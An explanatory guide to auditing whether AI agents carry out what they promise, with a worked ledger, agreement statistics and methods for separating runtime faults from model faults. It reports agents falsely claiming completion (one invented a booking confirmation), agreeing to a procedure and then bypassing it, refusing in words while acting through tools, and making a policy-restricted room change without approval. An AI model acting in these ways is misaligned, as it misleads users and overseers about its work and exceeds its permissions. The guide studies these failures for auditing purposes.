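# Auditing whether AI agents do what they promise, and telling runtime faults from model behaviour

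## What is a follow-through failure, and which parts of an agent can cause one?

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model act, for example by looking up prices, editing files, sending messages or booking journeys. Agents describe their work as they go, but their descriptions do not always match what they do. In 2025, a developer whose product ran on OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for making agents, tried moving it from GPT-4.1 to the newer GPT-5 and described the result in a forum thread, *GPT-5 Breaks the Agents SDK and Tool Calling*. When a user asked for the price of Tesla shares, the GPT-4.1 version looked it up. The GPT-5 version replied "I'll fetch you the price of TSLA!" but never called the tool that fetches prices.

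That reply contained a promise, which is a statement by the agent that it will do, or is doing, a specific piece of work that someone can check. A follow-through failure occurs when the agent has not done the promised work by the time it is due, and has neither openly withdrawn the promise nor reported it as blocked. An agent that answers "I can't reach the price service" hasn't delivered anything either, but this doesn't count as a follow-through failure because the user knows to look elsewhere.

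The developer guessed that OpenAI was sending the requests to smaller models without disclosing it. Another participant could not tell whether the fault lay in the toolkit or in their own code. According to the last reply in the thread, the problem went away with GPT-5.2, but nobody there established a cause. The fault could have been in the model, the runtime or the serving stack. The model is the trained network that produces text and requests for tool use. The runtime, also called the harness or scaffold, is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, stores its memory and determines when it stops. The serving stack is the set of servers and settings with which the provider runs the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and returns its output. The operator who deploys an agent typically chooses the model, controls some or all of the runtime, and cannot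 see into the serving stack.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user writes, "Get me the price of TSLA and email it to Maria." The runtime first builds a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding agent, lists the prompt's contents: standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the working directory, the earlier conversation, and the new message. The model has only this prompt and its training to work from. If the runtime leaves out the email tool, or trims Maria's address from the history, the model may promise an email that it cannot send, and the fault is the runtime's. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, warns that several GPT-5 models can stop early on long tasks if the runtime drops a label that distinguishes interim commentary from the final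 answer. The serving stack also affects the prompt. According to *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its current models, the company's servers discard the model's earlier reasoning when the runtime edits an earlier part of the conversation, which can make the answers worse.

The serving stack then runs the model on the prompt. The model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), the stack picks a token, and the process repeats until the output is complete. A fault at this step can spoil the output of a good model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults from August and September 2025, which users saw only as Claude getting worse: a routing error that sent requests to the wrong servers, a misconfiguration that could put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable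 token from consideration. The routing error affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in its worst hour.

The model returns text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request that the runtime carries out; here it would name the price tool and give "TSLA" as the argument. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. Text and tool calls are separate parts of the output, and nothing in the design forces them to agree. The model can write "I'll fetch the price" and leave out the call, which is what appears, from outside, to have happened in the GPT-5 case. It can also make the call with the wrong arguments, which the same developer saw less often. In another thread, *GPT-5.2 fails to call tools properly*, a developer found the input for a tool call inside an ordinary message, so the runtime had no call to carry out.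 Models can also refuse a forbidden action in words but perform it through a tool call, and *Mind the GAP* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this. All of these look like faults of the model, provided that the serving stack and the runtime passed its output on intact.

That proviso is hard to check. The runtime reads the call, checks that the tool exists and that the agent has permission to use it, and runs it. In *GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain tool*, a developer reports that, for some users, the tool that ran was not the one the model claimed to be calling. The developer's company had saved the calls as parsed by its runtime but not the provider's raw stream, so it could not tell whether the model, the stream or the runtime had caused the mismatch. A more ordinary obstacle is the runtime denying permission for a call. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the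 model then receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another route or reports that it could not proceed. Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's machines. The provider does the runtime's job for those tools, so the operator cannot inspect their failures directly.

The runtime adds the result, which contains the price, to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then asks the runtime to send the email. If the mail service returns an error but the runtime hides it and passes back an empty result, the runtime is at fault, because nothing in the prompt shows that the email wasn't sent. If the prompt includes the error message and the model still writes "Sent!", the model is at fault.

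Bolin, Anthropic and GitHub all describe agents whose loop repeats until the model produces a response without a tool call. This stopping rule helps explain broken promises. If the model writes "I'll fetch the price" and includes a tool call, the loop continues. If it writes the sentence without a tool call, the runtime treats it as the final answer and hands control back to the user, so the agent stops without fetching the price. A participant in another forum thread, *Agents yield plans instead of answers*, proposed requiring the agent to call a special "finish task" tool before the loop can end. An operator may therefore be able to fix the failure in the runtime even when the model made the mistake.

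A run can also end too early for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote. Anthropic's toolkit lets operators cap the number of tool-use rounds or the money spent. In the documentation's example of an agent fixing failing tests, a cap of two rounds would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. The provider's servers can also cut off a response at a length limit, or pause a long series of searches until the runtime resumes it. Anthropic leaves these cases to the operator's code, and a runtime that treats every stop as a completion will deliver an incomplete result as if it were finished.

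A run is all the model and tool steps behind one request. The reply the user gets from a run is a turn, and a conversation of many turns is a session. (Anthropic's toolkit and GitHub both use "turn" for a single pass through the loop, which causes confusion when people compare limits or logs.) The last thing the model writes in a run is its report, such as "TSLA is at 412 dollars and I've emailed Maria." The transcript is the runtime's stored record of the messages, tool calls and tool results.

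Blame is harder to divide than this walk through the loop suggests, because a model behaves differently in different runtimes. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) instructed six models to open a set of files one at a time. Under the default conditions, none of them complied in any session. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then bypassed it every time. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose from 0% to about 75%, so the failures depended on both the model's behaviour and the tools the runtime gave it. The models were older, GPT-4o among them, and Shin worked alone and built the benchmark, but the manipulation is simple and the effect is large.

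### Five kinds of failure

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Plan-only turn | The agent writes "I'll fetch the price" and ends its reply without a tool call. |
| Work that stalls midway | The agent promises to fix three failing tests, fixes one and stops. |
| Action that failed unnoticed | The mail service returns an error, and the agent moves on to the next task as if the email had gone out. |
| Forgotten deferred promise | The agent writes "I'll send it tonight", and no run starts that night. |
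| False completion report | The agent writes "I've submitted your refund request", and the company's records contain no refund. |

In *Agents yield plans instead of answers*, a developer noted that plan-only turns usually came when a tool was missing or had failed, but sometimes when neither was true. Plan-only turns did not disappear with GPT-5. OpenAI still offers operators of GPT-6.2 a ready-made instruction telling the model to carry out its next steps itself if it is about to end a turn on a plan or a suggestion. Giving a plan the user asked for is not a failure, and neither is stopping to ask before doing something irreversible. Stalled work is harder to spot than a plan-only turn because the transcript is full of real activity and lacks only the remaining steps.

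Deferred promises have had the closest analysis. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, start from the chatbot that offers to remind its user tomorrow although it will not run again until the user writes. They call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. The agent may lack a tool for the action ("I'll email you the summary", with no email tool). It may have no scheduler to start it at the right time. Or the promise may depend on someone whom the agent cannot instruct, as in "A colleague will call you back." Tang and colleagues keep all of these apart from the case in which a scheduler exists and the agent promises the reminder without calling it. An auditor can identify either failure on the day of the promise, from the reply and the list of tools, without waiting for tomorrow. (Their "commitment" covers only work due after the turn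 ends, so it is narrower than a promise.)

Operators routinely give the model a list of its tools but almost never tell it whether it will run again. When Tang and colleagues added a few plain sentences with that information, the failure rate of four small open-weight models with no tools fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. Roughly half of these failures therefore came from facts that the runtime had left out of the prompt. The same sentences made no difference when the models had a scheduler. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of its replies without tools even without that information, mostly because it declined or explained what the user could do instead.

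A false completion report does the most direct harm, because the user stops checking. One participant in the GPT-5 thread ran a booking app for ground transport whose agent failed to call the booking function and then invented a confirmation number. A false report can also lead to later errors. The engineering blog tianpan.co gives the hypothetical example of a travel agent that says early in a session that it has held a seat on the 8 a.m. flight, when it has not. The runtime includes that statement in every later prompt as part of the conversation history, and a few turns later the agent is choosing a hotel to go with the flight.

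The kinds overlap. When an email fails unnoticed in the middle of a run, the agent often still reports "emailed Maria" at the end, which results in both an unnoticed failure and a false report.

### Promise against deed, report against deed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Their method uses three records that a session can leave: the plan the agent stated, the log of tool calls it executed, and its closing report. The model writes the plan and the report, while the runtime records each call in the log. An auditor can therefore check both the plan and the report against a record the model did not write.

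An agent can fail either comparison and pass the other. The GPT-5 agent that never fetched the share price broke its promise but made no false report, since it reported nothing. An agent that makes the edit it promised but falsely adds that it ran the tests has kept its promise and made a false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) looks for false reports of this sort. The researchers ask agents to review a folder of files, then check whether any agent that claims a complete review opened every file. The agent need not have promised anything beforehand.

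Some of the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested skipped files and submitted a review that neither claimed full coverage nor admitted the gap. They call this "omission" and count it as misleading but not as an overclaim. If the agent had earlier written "I'll go through every file", comparing that promise with what it did reveals the omission, but checking the review for false statements does not, because it contains none. An agent that writes that it read thirty of the fifty files passes on both counts.

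Comparing what an agent promised with what it did should allow for some changes of plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure how far the executed steps depart from the planned ones. By that measure, an agent that finds a better route halfway through will depart far from its plan, even if it delivers exactly what it promised. Most promises should be judged by the result, but a promise about method, like the one Shin's models gave, is an exception. If an auditor asks for each file to be opened separately, a single batch command does not meet that request, however good the summary is.

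Neither comparison requires judging the agent's intent. Smyth and colleagues define an agent as overclaiming if its final response contradicts the evidence in its own context, whatever the reason and whether or not the task succeeded. Leaving intent out also helps in practice, because an auditor who starts by asking whether the agent lied has already assumed that the model was at fault. Maria's missing email looks the same to her whether the model never requested it or the runtime lost the request.

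The remaining judgements are about language. Tang and colleagues do not count "I can set reminders" as a commitment, because it describes an ability. They report offers such as "Want me to draft it?" separately, because the agent will run again when the user answers. People can apply such rules consistently. Two annotators who independently labelled the same 100 replies from a written protocol agreed on the outcome with a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

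## How do you audit an agent's promises against what it delivered?

The audit produces a ledger with one row for each promise. The auditor first chooses the period and the versions to compare, and defines what counts as a promise. They then extract every promise from the transcripts, give each one a due time, look for evidence that the agent did the work, and assign a verdict. Finally, they compute the failure rates. The choices made at each step can change those rates considerably, so the auditor should write those choices down before reading the transcripts.

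### The period, the versions and the log

The audit period covers the dates on which the agent made its promises. The search for evidence has to run past the end of that period, because a promise made on the last evening to send a report the next day falls due after the period ends. If the operator upgraded the runtime during the period, each promise belongs to the version that was running when the agent made it. Promises made before the upgrade but due after it are best counted separately, because either version, or the upgrade itself, could have caused a failure.

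Later comparisons depend on what the log recorded at the time. An agent's instructions and settings come from several places, including the runtime and the model's provider, and as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out, this can make it hard to reconstruct afterwards what the agent had in front of it. At a minimum, each log entry should hold these fields:

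| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime version | Release number of the runtime and its plugins | The operator needs to know which of its own changes were live |
| Model name | The full, dated name that came back with the response | A general name can start pointing to a newer model without notice |
| Provider | The company whose servers ran the model | Two providers can run the same weights with different software |
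| Settings | Temperature (how randomly the stack picks tokens), reasoning effort, output limit | Any of these can affect how often the agent stops early |
| Prompt version | A fingerprint of the standing instructions and tool definitions | Small edits to a prompt are easy to forget |
| Run identifier | One number shared by all the steps behind a request, with the session and the time | The promised work may come several steps after the promise |
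| Stop reason | Final answer, round limit, length limit, error or user interruption | An agent that stopped differs from one that the runtime cut off |

An auditor should take the model's name from the response, not from the runtime's configuration. *Orchestrating with GPT 5.5*, a guide for operators of the open-source agent runtime OpenClaw, warns that a single server error can switch a channel from GPT-5.5 to the older GPT-5.3 Codex for days. An auditor who relied on the configuration would then attribute GPT-5.3 Codex's broken promises to GPT-5.5.

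The auditor's tools also need version numbers. If a language model extracts the promises, rewording its prompt can change the measured failure rate even when the agent hasn't changed. Tang and colleagues stored a fingerprint of the prompt with every judgement their automatic checker made.

An auditor checking an agent's promises should keep runs that ended early, because they are a likely place to find unfinished work. Removing incomplete runs is a common step in cleaning log data. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and other organisations, removes them in its worked example. That example checks whether a test of hacking skills worked as intended, and removing incomplete runs is reasonable for that purpose.

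### Defining and extracting promises

"I'll fetch the price" is specific enough to count as a promise, but "I'll do my best" is not. Many cases fall between these, so the auditor needs a written list of what to include and exclude. Tang and colleagues exclude suggestions to the user, statements of limits ("I can't contact you tomorrow") and closing courtesies ("I'm here if you need me"). They also exclude text that the agent writes on the user's behalf, such as "I will follow up next week" in a cover letter, because the promise is the applicant's. Offers and conditional promises, such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it", go into a separate count.

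Their rules also leave out work that the agent announces for the current turn. A follow-through audit has to include these announcements, because plan-only turns consist of them.

The rules must also define what counts as one promise. "I'll look up the price and email it to Maria" should count as two, since the agent can keep one and break the other. But a coding agent may write something like "Let me read the config" before each of fifty tool calls, and counting all fifty would make one broken promise hard to notice among the trivial kept ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich ran into this problem with plans. In 535 coding sessions where the agent left both a formal task list and a prose plan, the two matched poorly, averaging 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task lists followed the user's request, while the prose described the next few steps in the code. A sensible rule is to count promises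 of things the user asked for and ignore the steps towards them, unless the user asked for a particular method.

In a small audit, people can read every transcript and copy out the promises. For a larger one, a language model can do the first pass. The detector built by Tang and colleagues returns the agent's exact words, the promised action, who is to carry it out, what triggers it, any mention of time, and a confidence score. It is not given the agent's list of tools, so it cannot apply different standards to different setups. On their own benchmark, 94% of the replies it flagged contained a promise, and it flagged 69% of all the replies that contained one. It performed far worse on ordinary chat logs, where people checked 49 of the empty promises it had flagged and confirmed only seven. Most of the others were lines in stories, emails and role-play, or descriptions of what the reply was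 about to do. Accuracy on one kind of conversation is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another, and the auditor should check a sample from the agent under audit.

### Extraction by word list

A method that needs fewer resources is to search the agent's messages for phrases that typically promise action. According to *Orchestrating with GPT 5.5*, the model would sometimes answer an OpenClaw user with "On it" or "Running it now" and end the run without doing anything. The guide describes a plugin, the tool narration guard, that catches some of these cases. The plugin records each tool call under the current run's ID and searches the model's text for phrases such as "on it", "working on it" and "I'll handle". If it finds one and the whole run contains no tool calls, it flags a violation, adds a visible warning to the message and puts a reminder into the model's next prompt. Three violations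 within ten minutes trigger a stronger reminder.

The plugin counts tool calls over the whole run because counting them per message gives false alarms. An agent may call a tool, read the result, write "Got it, running the second search" and make the next call in a separate message. The message with the promise then contains no tool call, although the agent keeps the promise seconds later. Messages without calls can be very common. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a study of 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by agents based on nine models, found two agents that called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to call one every time. The runtime sent an automatic request to continue after each message without a call, so these messages didn't end the attempt. But UK AISI found statements in the text more reliably when a language model scanned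 one message at a time than when it scanned whole transcripts. An auditor can therefore look for promises in each message and for the promised work across the whole run.

Word lists miss many promises. The guard's list includes "I'll" only before "go", "handle", "run" or "start", so it would have missed "I'll fetch you the price of TSLA!", the broken promise from the GPT-5 thread. OpenClaw's *GPT-5.5 / Codex agentic parity* introduces an optional rule for retrying plan-only turns. As of April 2026, that rule recognised "I'll" and "let me" but not "Great. I'm running it now." In the chat logs that Tang and colleagues studied, about 14% of the turns their detector flagged for an empty promise contained none of their cue words.

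These gaps are especially troublesome when you compare models. Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "not able", but missed clear refusals because the wording varied, particularly between generations of models. A word list fitted to an old model's phrasing could likewise miss a new model's promises, making the failure rate seem to fall after an upgrade.

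The guard can also flag turns in which the agent has broken no promise. It would flag "I'll start once you confirm the date", although the agent is right to wait, and it could flag "a cake with candles on it" because the phrase contains "on it". A single tool call of any kind also clears the entire run, so an agent that promises an email, checks the time and stops would pass. The guard is useful as a live warning about one kind of plan-only turn, but its count of violations is not a failure rate. If it reports nothing for a week, the agent may be keeping its promises or the list may be too short, as the guide acknowledges.

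### Due times and verdicts

Work that the agent announces for the current turn is due when the run ends. "Tonight" can mean midnight in the user's time zone. "When the build finishes" requires a record of when the build finished. "I'll get back to you" gives no time, so the rules need a default, such as 24 hours. OpenClaw has an optional feature that can help with promises of later work. After a reply, a language model looks for follow-ups, and OpenClaw stores each one with the agent, the session, the channel and a due window. The list is incomplete for an audit because the feature keeps only high-confidence cases and leaves exact reminders to the scheduler.

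The auditor then looks for evidence that the agent kept each promise. This may be a tool call in the log, but it is better to check the thing the work should have changed. It helps to write down what would count as proof of each promise before searching for it.

A promise is kept if the evidence shows that the agent did all the work by the due time, and broken if the agent did not do it and said nothing. It is "blocked and disclosed" if the agent told the user by the due time that it could not do the work. The message has to reach the user, so an error in a log file doesn't count as disclosure.

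The verdict "partly kept" needs a narrow definition, or auditors will overuse it. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted agents' claims by hand into supported, partly supported and unsupported, they rated 77% partly supported. They then switched to a forced choice between supported and unsupported. An auditor can keep the middle verdict by reserving it for promises with countable parts, such as fixing three tests, where the agent completed some parts and did not mention the rest.

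A promise is withdrawn if the person owed the work cancels it, or if the agent openly tells that person before the due time that it will not do the work. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, argue that in a shared channel only the person owed the work, or someone authorised by that person or the operator, can release the agent. In their simulated office, where the operator had set no policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped a promise in 83% of runs after a colleague with no such authority cancelled it. An auditor should mark those promises as broken unless the agent checked with the person who made the request. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, still did the work in 69% of runs after the requester had cancelled it. A ledger that records only missing work would list those promises as kept, so the auditor should note unwanted work separately.

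The last verdict, uncheckable, is for promises that were specific enough to check but whose evidence is missing or inaccessible. It doesn't cover vague statements, which are left out of the ledger.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator audits one week of an office assistant's work. The assistant ran on one runtime version and one model all week. It made ten promises in twelve sessions, all in the six labelled A to F.

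| No. | Session | Promise | Due | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Fetch the price of TSLA | End of run | No tool call in the run | Broken |
| 2 | A | Fetch the price, after the user asks again | End of run | The price tool returned 412 dollars | Kept |
| 3 | A | Email the price to Maria | End of run | The mail service returned an error, and the reply says so | Blocked and disclosed |
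| 4 | B | Fix three failing tests | End of run | One test passes, two fail, and the reply doesn't mention them | Partly kept |
| 5 | B | Rerun the full set of tests | End of run | The log shows a full test run after the last edit | Kept |
| 6 | C | Send the sales summary tonight | Midnight | No run started and the outbox is empty | Broken |
| 7 | C | Post the figures in a client's channel | End of run | The log breaks off and the operator cannot see the channel | Uncheckable |
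| 8 | D | Book a room for Thursday | Wednesday, 5 p.m. | The user cancelled the request on Tuesday | Withdrawn |
| 9 | E | Move a call from 3 p.m. to 4 p.m. | End of run | The calendar shows 4 p.m. | Kept |
| 10 | F | Check the air fares again at 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. | The runtime saved no logs that evening | Uncheckable |

Promise 1 still counts as broken even though the agent fetched the price on the second attempt, because the user had to notice the failure and ask again. Promise 3 would have been broken if the agent had left the error out of its reply, and saying "I've emailed Maria" would also have falsely reported the task as complete.

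The agent broke two promises and partly kept one. The failure rate depends on what the auditor divides by and on how the partly kept promise counts:

| Denominator | Broken only | Broken or partly kept |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 promises | 20% | 30% |
| 8 checkable promises | 25% | 38% |
| All 12 sessions | 17% | 25% |
| 6 sessions with a promise | 33% | 50% |

The session rows show the share of sessions with at least one failure. The same week of work therefore has a failure rate anywhere from 17% to 50%, depending on which row is used. If an operator compares 17% last month with 50% this month, the two months could be identical.

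The two uncheckable promises add further uncertainty. The failure rate is 30% (three of ten) if the agent kept both and 50% (five of ten) if it broke both. Leaving them out gives 38% (three of eight), but this assumes the agent broke them about as often as the others. That may well be wrong, because a crash that destroys a log can also stop the work.

The best main figure for comparing versions is the share of checkable promises that the agent broke or only partly kept. A partly kept promise counts as a follow-through failure because the agent left promised work undone without saying so. This figure should appear with the number of uncheckable promises and the range of failure shares they allow. The rate per session is also worth reporting because it shows how many conversations were affected, but it tends to rise as sessions get longer and contain more promises.

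An agent's rate of empty promises can change when it starts to talk differently, even if the definition of the denominator stays fixed. Tang and colleagues found that 100% of the agents' own promises of later action were empty in the setup without tools, since the agents had no means of acting on them. When the denominator also included offers and promises that depended on the user's next message, the rate fell to 53.1%, although the agents' behaviour was the same. With that denominator, a new version of an agent could improve its score just by offering help more often.

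An agent can also break fewer promises by refusing more work, so an audit should report the refusal rate alongside the failure rate. When Tang and colleagues strictly instructed models that had a scheduler not to promise anything they had not scheduled, the failure rate fell by 4.4 percentage points, but refusals of requests the models could have fulfilled rose by 8.8 points.

### Two small audits

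Published audits of everyday agent work are rare, and two small ones from 2026 show how much the method matters. *The drift-rate scoreboard* (2026) examined commits (saved code changes) that AI agents made in 12 public projects. Each commit has a message, such as "fix the login bug", and a diff, which records what changed. Because the message describes finished work, the scoreboard checks agents' reports of their work rather than their promises, but the procedure is similar.

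A program audited 3,000 commits and found a checkable claim in 1,715 of them. The diff supported the claim in 1,694 cases but not in the other 21, or 1.2%. The project then sorted the 21 by hand. Nine were documentation edits with loosely worded messages, five were claims about tests in commits that had removed lines from tests, and in four the program had misread the word "test". Only three, or 0.17% of the checkable claims, were clearly false reports, in which the message claimed a fix and the commit changed nothing. Before the project corrected three faults in the program, the rate for the same commits had been 5.1%, 30 times the 0.17% that remained after the hand sort.

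Sorting the flagged cases by hand can lower the rate but not raise it, because any false claims the program missed are among the 1,694 that passed. The check is also lenient, since a real fix to the wrong bug passes, as dos-kernel's companion page, *How AI built the software you already use*, explains. The commits came from established projects where people review changes, and the program could not find unlabelled work by agents. The low rate is encouraging for commit messages in such projects, but it cannot be applied to an unsupervised assistant. The companion page lists 18 outside projects, all scoring 100%, but dos-kernel names an outside project only if its result is clean.

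The other audit covers promises to do something later. M-CARE's *Deferral Decay* (2026), one of a series of case reports on agent faults written in the style of clinical notes, describes an agent called Hazel_OC that tracked its own deferred tasks for 30 days. Its failure rate ranged from 34% to 62%, depending on what it counted. Of the 89 to-dos the agent had written in its memory files, it completed 31, cancelled 3 and left 55 (62%) unresolved. It also counted 147 deferred promises, of which it never fulfilled 60 (41%). A supplement dated one day later gives 142 promises over 30 days, of which the agent broke 48 (34%).

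The due time matters just as much. Hazel_OC fulfilled 52 of the 147 promises within 24 hours and another 35 later. Its failure rate is 65% if the default due time is 24 hours, and 41% if there is no deadline. Of the 35 late completions, 23 came only after its user sent a reminder.

This is weak evidence about agents in general. The agent did its own counting, nobody checked the count against a log, and the report covers a single user and an unnamed model. M-CARE also states that changes to the agent's routine raised the share of resolved tasks from 59% to 93%, but only the 93% includes cancelled tasks. Audits still seem worthwhile, because the user asked about only 11 of the 60 abandoned tasks. An operator who waited for complaints would have heard about fewer than one in five.

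### Two coders and rules set in advance

Some verdicts will always require judgement, and a person who expects the new version to be worse may read doubtful cases that way. At least two coders should therefore judge the promises independently, without knowing which version made them. Someone else can shuffle the transcripts and remove version numbers, model names and dates, although the style of the replies can still reveal which model wrote them. Tang and colleagues' annotators could not see which model had written a reply or what the automatic checker had decided. Half of their sample came from replies in which the checker had found nothing, so the researchers could measure its misses as well as its false alarms.

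Annotators don't always label independently. For some labels in *SWE-chat* (2026), the collection of coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the second annotator reviewed the first one's answers and accepted or changed them. This saves time, but the two may agree partly because the second deferred to the first.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

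κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each verdict. Correcting for chance matters most when failures are rare. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), human annotators and a committee of three language models looked for rule violations in 30 runs of an agent benchmark. They agreed on 24 runs, so p_o is 0.80. The humans found violations in five runs and the committee in three, with only one run in common. By chance, both would report a violation in 5/30 × 3/30 of the runs, or 1.7%, and no violation in 25/30 × 27/30, or 75%, so p_e is about 0.77. Kappa is then 0.03 / 0.23, or roughly 0.14. The committee missed four of the five violations despite the 80% agreement. If both sides had found violations in half of the runs, the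 same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

Agreement also falls as the categories get finer. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), two people labelling agents' actions agreed with a kappa of 0.81 on broad types and 0.44 on subtypes. An auditor should compute kappa for all six verdicts and again for the simple split between failure and no failure, because the main rate depends only on that split. Coders can discuss their disagreements and agree on a final verdict, but kappa has to be computed from the verdicts they gave before the discussion.

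Sometimes an audit has to drop a category because language models and people don't label it consistently. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking agents, used two language models to label misleading messages and compared their labels with a person's. Agreement was good on messages that denied something the agent had done, with kappas of 0.81 and 0.92. For a vaguer category, messages that otherwise misrepresented the status of a request, kappa was at most 0.09, and the researchers did not interpret it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich made a similar decision. They set a pass mark of 0.75 before checking how well a language model extracted plans, and the model scored 0.81. Separately, the model judged whether the log supported an agent's claims, but its kappa against hand coding was only 0.185, so they drew no conclusions from those judgments.

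Setting such marks beforehand prevents an auditor from choosing the rule that gives the result they prefer. The dates, the list of what counts as a promise, the default due time, the verdicts, the main denominator and the treatment of uncheckable cases should be set beforehand for the same reason. UK AISI had no such protocol for its manual review and later listed this as a limitation, noting that a tighter protocol could have standardised what reviewers recorded and how they sampled transcripts.

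An auditor can't write good rules without seeing some transcripts, so they should try the rules out on a small batch and leave that batch out of the results. Wei and colleagues tuned their prompts and automatic judge on two kinds of office task and reported results for the other six. If the rules don't cover a case that turns up later, the auditor can add a rule, apply it to every transcript from both versions, and publish the rate with and without the new rule.

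## What evidence settles whether the work was done?

In the example ledger, the agent's promise to move a call counts as kept because the calendar shows the new time. An auditor who relied on the agent's own statement would have reached the same verdict even if the agent had moved nothing. An audit can draw on five kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Example | What it can miss |
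|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | "I've moved your call to 4 p.m." | Work that the agent never attempted, or that failed |
| A tool call in the log | A call to the calendar tool with the new time | Calls that failed or changed the wrong meeting |
| The tool's success message | The calendar tool returned "updated" | Changes to the wrong record, and steps the agent left out |
| A state check | The calendar shows the call at 4 p.m. | Anything the check's author did not think to include |
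| A person's inspection of the result | The user opens the invitation and reads it | Details the person overlooks or cannot see |

State checks and human review work best together. A state check is exact and easy to repeat, so an auditor can run it on every promise that has a checkable result. A person can notice problems that no check covers, such as a sales summary that contains last month's figures, but can only look at a sample.

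The ranking assumes that the agent promised a result. For a promise about method, the log of tool calls is the best evidence.

### How often the weaker evidence misleads

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and four universities, measured how much the weaker kinds of evidence miss. They built ThinkingBox, a sandbox for testing agents on office work, with a benchmark of 507 tasks at five fictional companies, including a hotel group and a car insurer. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes records through tools. Each model attempts each task 20 times, each time from a fresh copy of the same records.

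Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty. ThinkingBox catches this by comparing the final database with the one the task should have produced, in which the booking contains the request and the support ticket is closed with the right resolution. The order of the tool calls doesn't matter, since an agent can retry a lookup or read the ticket first and still do the job.

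Li and colleagues analysed 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. Many of the failed runs looked successful by weaker standards:

| What the run showed | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A final reply that signalled completion and asked no question | 84.9% |
| The same, plus a tool call that changes records | 80.9% |
| The same, plus no error in the last tool response | 67.2% |

The other 41,827 runs passed. Even if all of them also showed all three signs, at least 56% of the runs that looked finished had failed. That share would be lower for a stronger agent, because these models failed two-thirds of their runs.

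In most failed runs, the agent changed something but got it wrong. The final database had a wrong value in 78% of failed runs, an unwanted change in 43% and a missing change in 25%, and some runs had more than one of these errors. An auditor who searched the log for a call to the update tool would often have found one, even though the run had failed.

An auditor learns more from reading all the error messages than from reading only the last. In about 80% of failures, averaged across models, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. But an agent can hit an error, correct its request and finish the job, so an error in the log does not prove that it broke its promise.

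One success is also weak evidence that an agent will succeed the next time. In 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, Kimi-K3 completed 476 tasks at least once but only 68 every time. Claude Opus 5 completed 401 at least once and 241 every time. Each promise needs its own evidence, even when the agent has done the job before.

### What state checks and people miss

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a hotel guest who wants to swap a suite for a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 runs, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money, closed the ticket and told the guest the change was done. What it told the guest was true, and a check of the room type alone would have passed these runs. ThinkingBox failed them because it compares the whole database with the expected one.

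Few operators can do that on a live system, where other people are changing the same records. Before each run, an operator can instead save a copy of the records the agent is able to change, then list the differences afterwards. The auditor also needs to know who made each change, because the calendar would look right even if a colleague had moved the call to 4 p.m. and the agent had done nothing.

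A check can also target the wrong location. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, can run commands on the user's machine, on a remote server or in a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files. *Hermes Agent's Most Dangerous Bug Looks Like Success* explains that a file created in a container may not exist in the folder the user is looking at. The guide recommends asking the agent for an "action receipt" that lists the command, where it ran and the output of a separate check. Receipts help an auditor find the right place to look, but the model writes them, so the auditor should compare them with the runtime's log.

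State checks don't usually cover what the agent told the user. In 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, the final message has no effect on the verdict, so an agent that did the work but described it wrongly would pass. The other 30 tasks add a narrow question for an LLM judge, such as whether the reply said that a room preference was subject to availability.

The checking software can fail too. Li and colleagues counted system errors, including failures of the test itself, as failed runs. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version of ThinkingBox that reports infrastructure failures separately. An audit of promises should also separate these cases and record them as uncheckable, because a crashed check is not evidence that the agent broke a promise.

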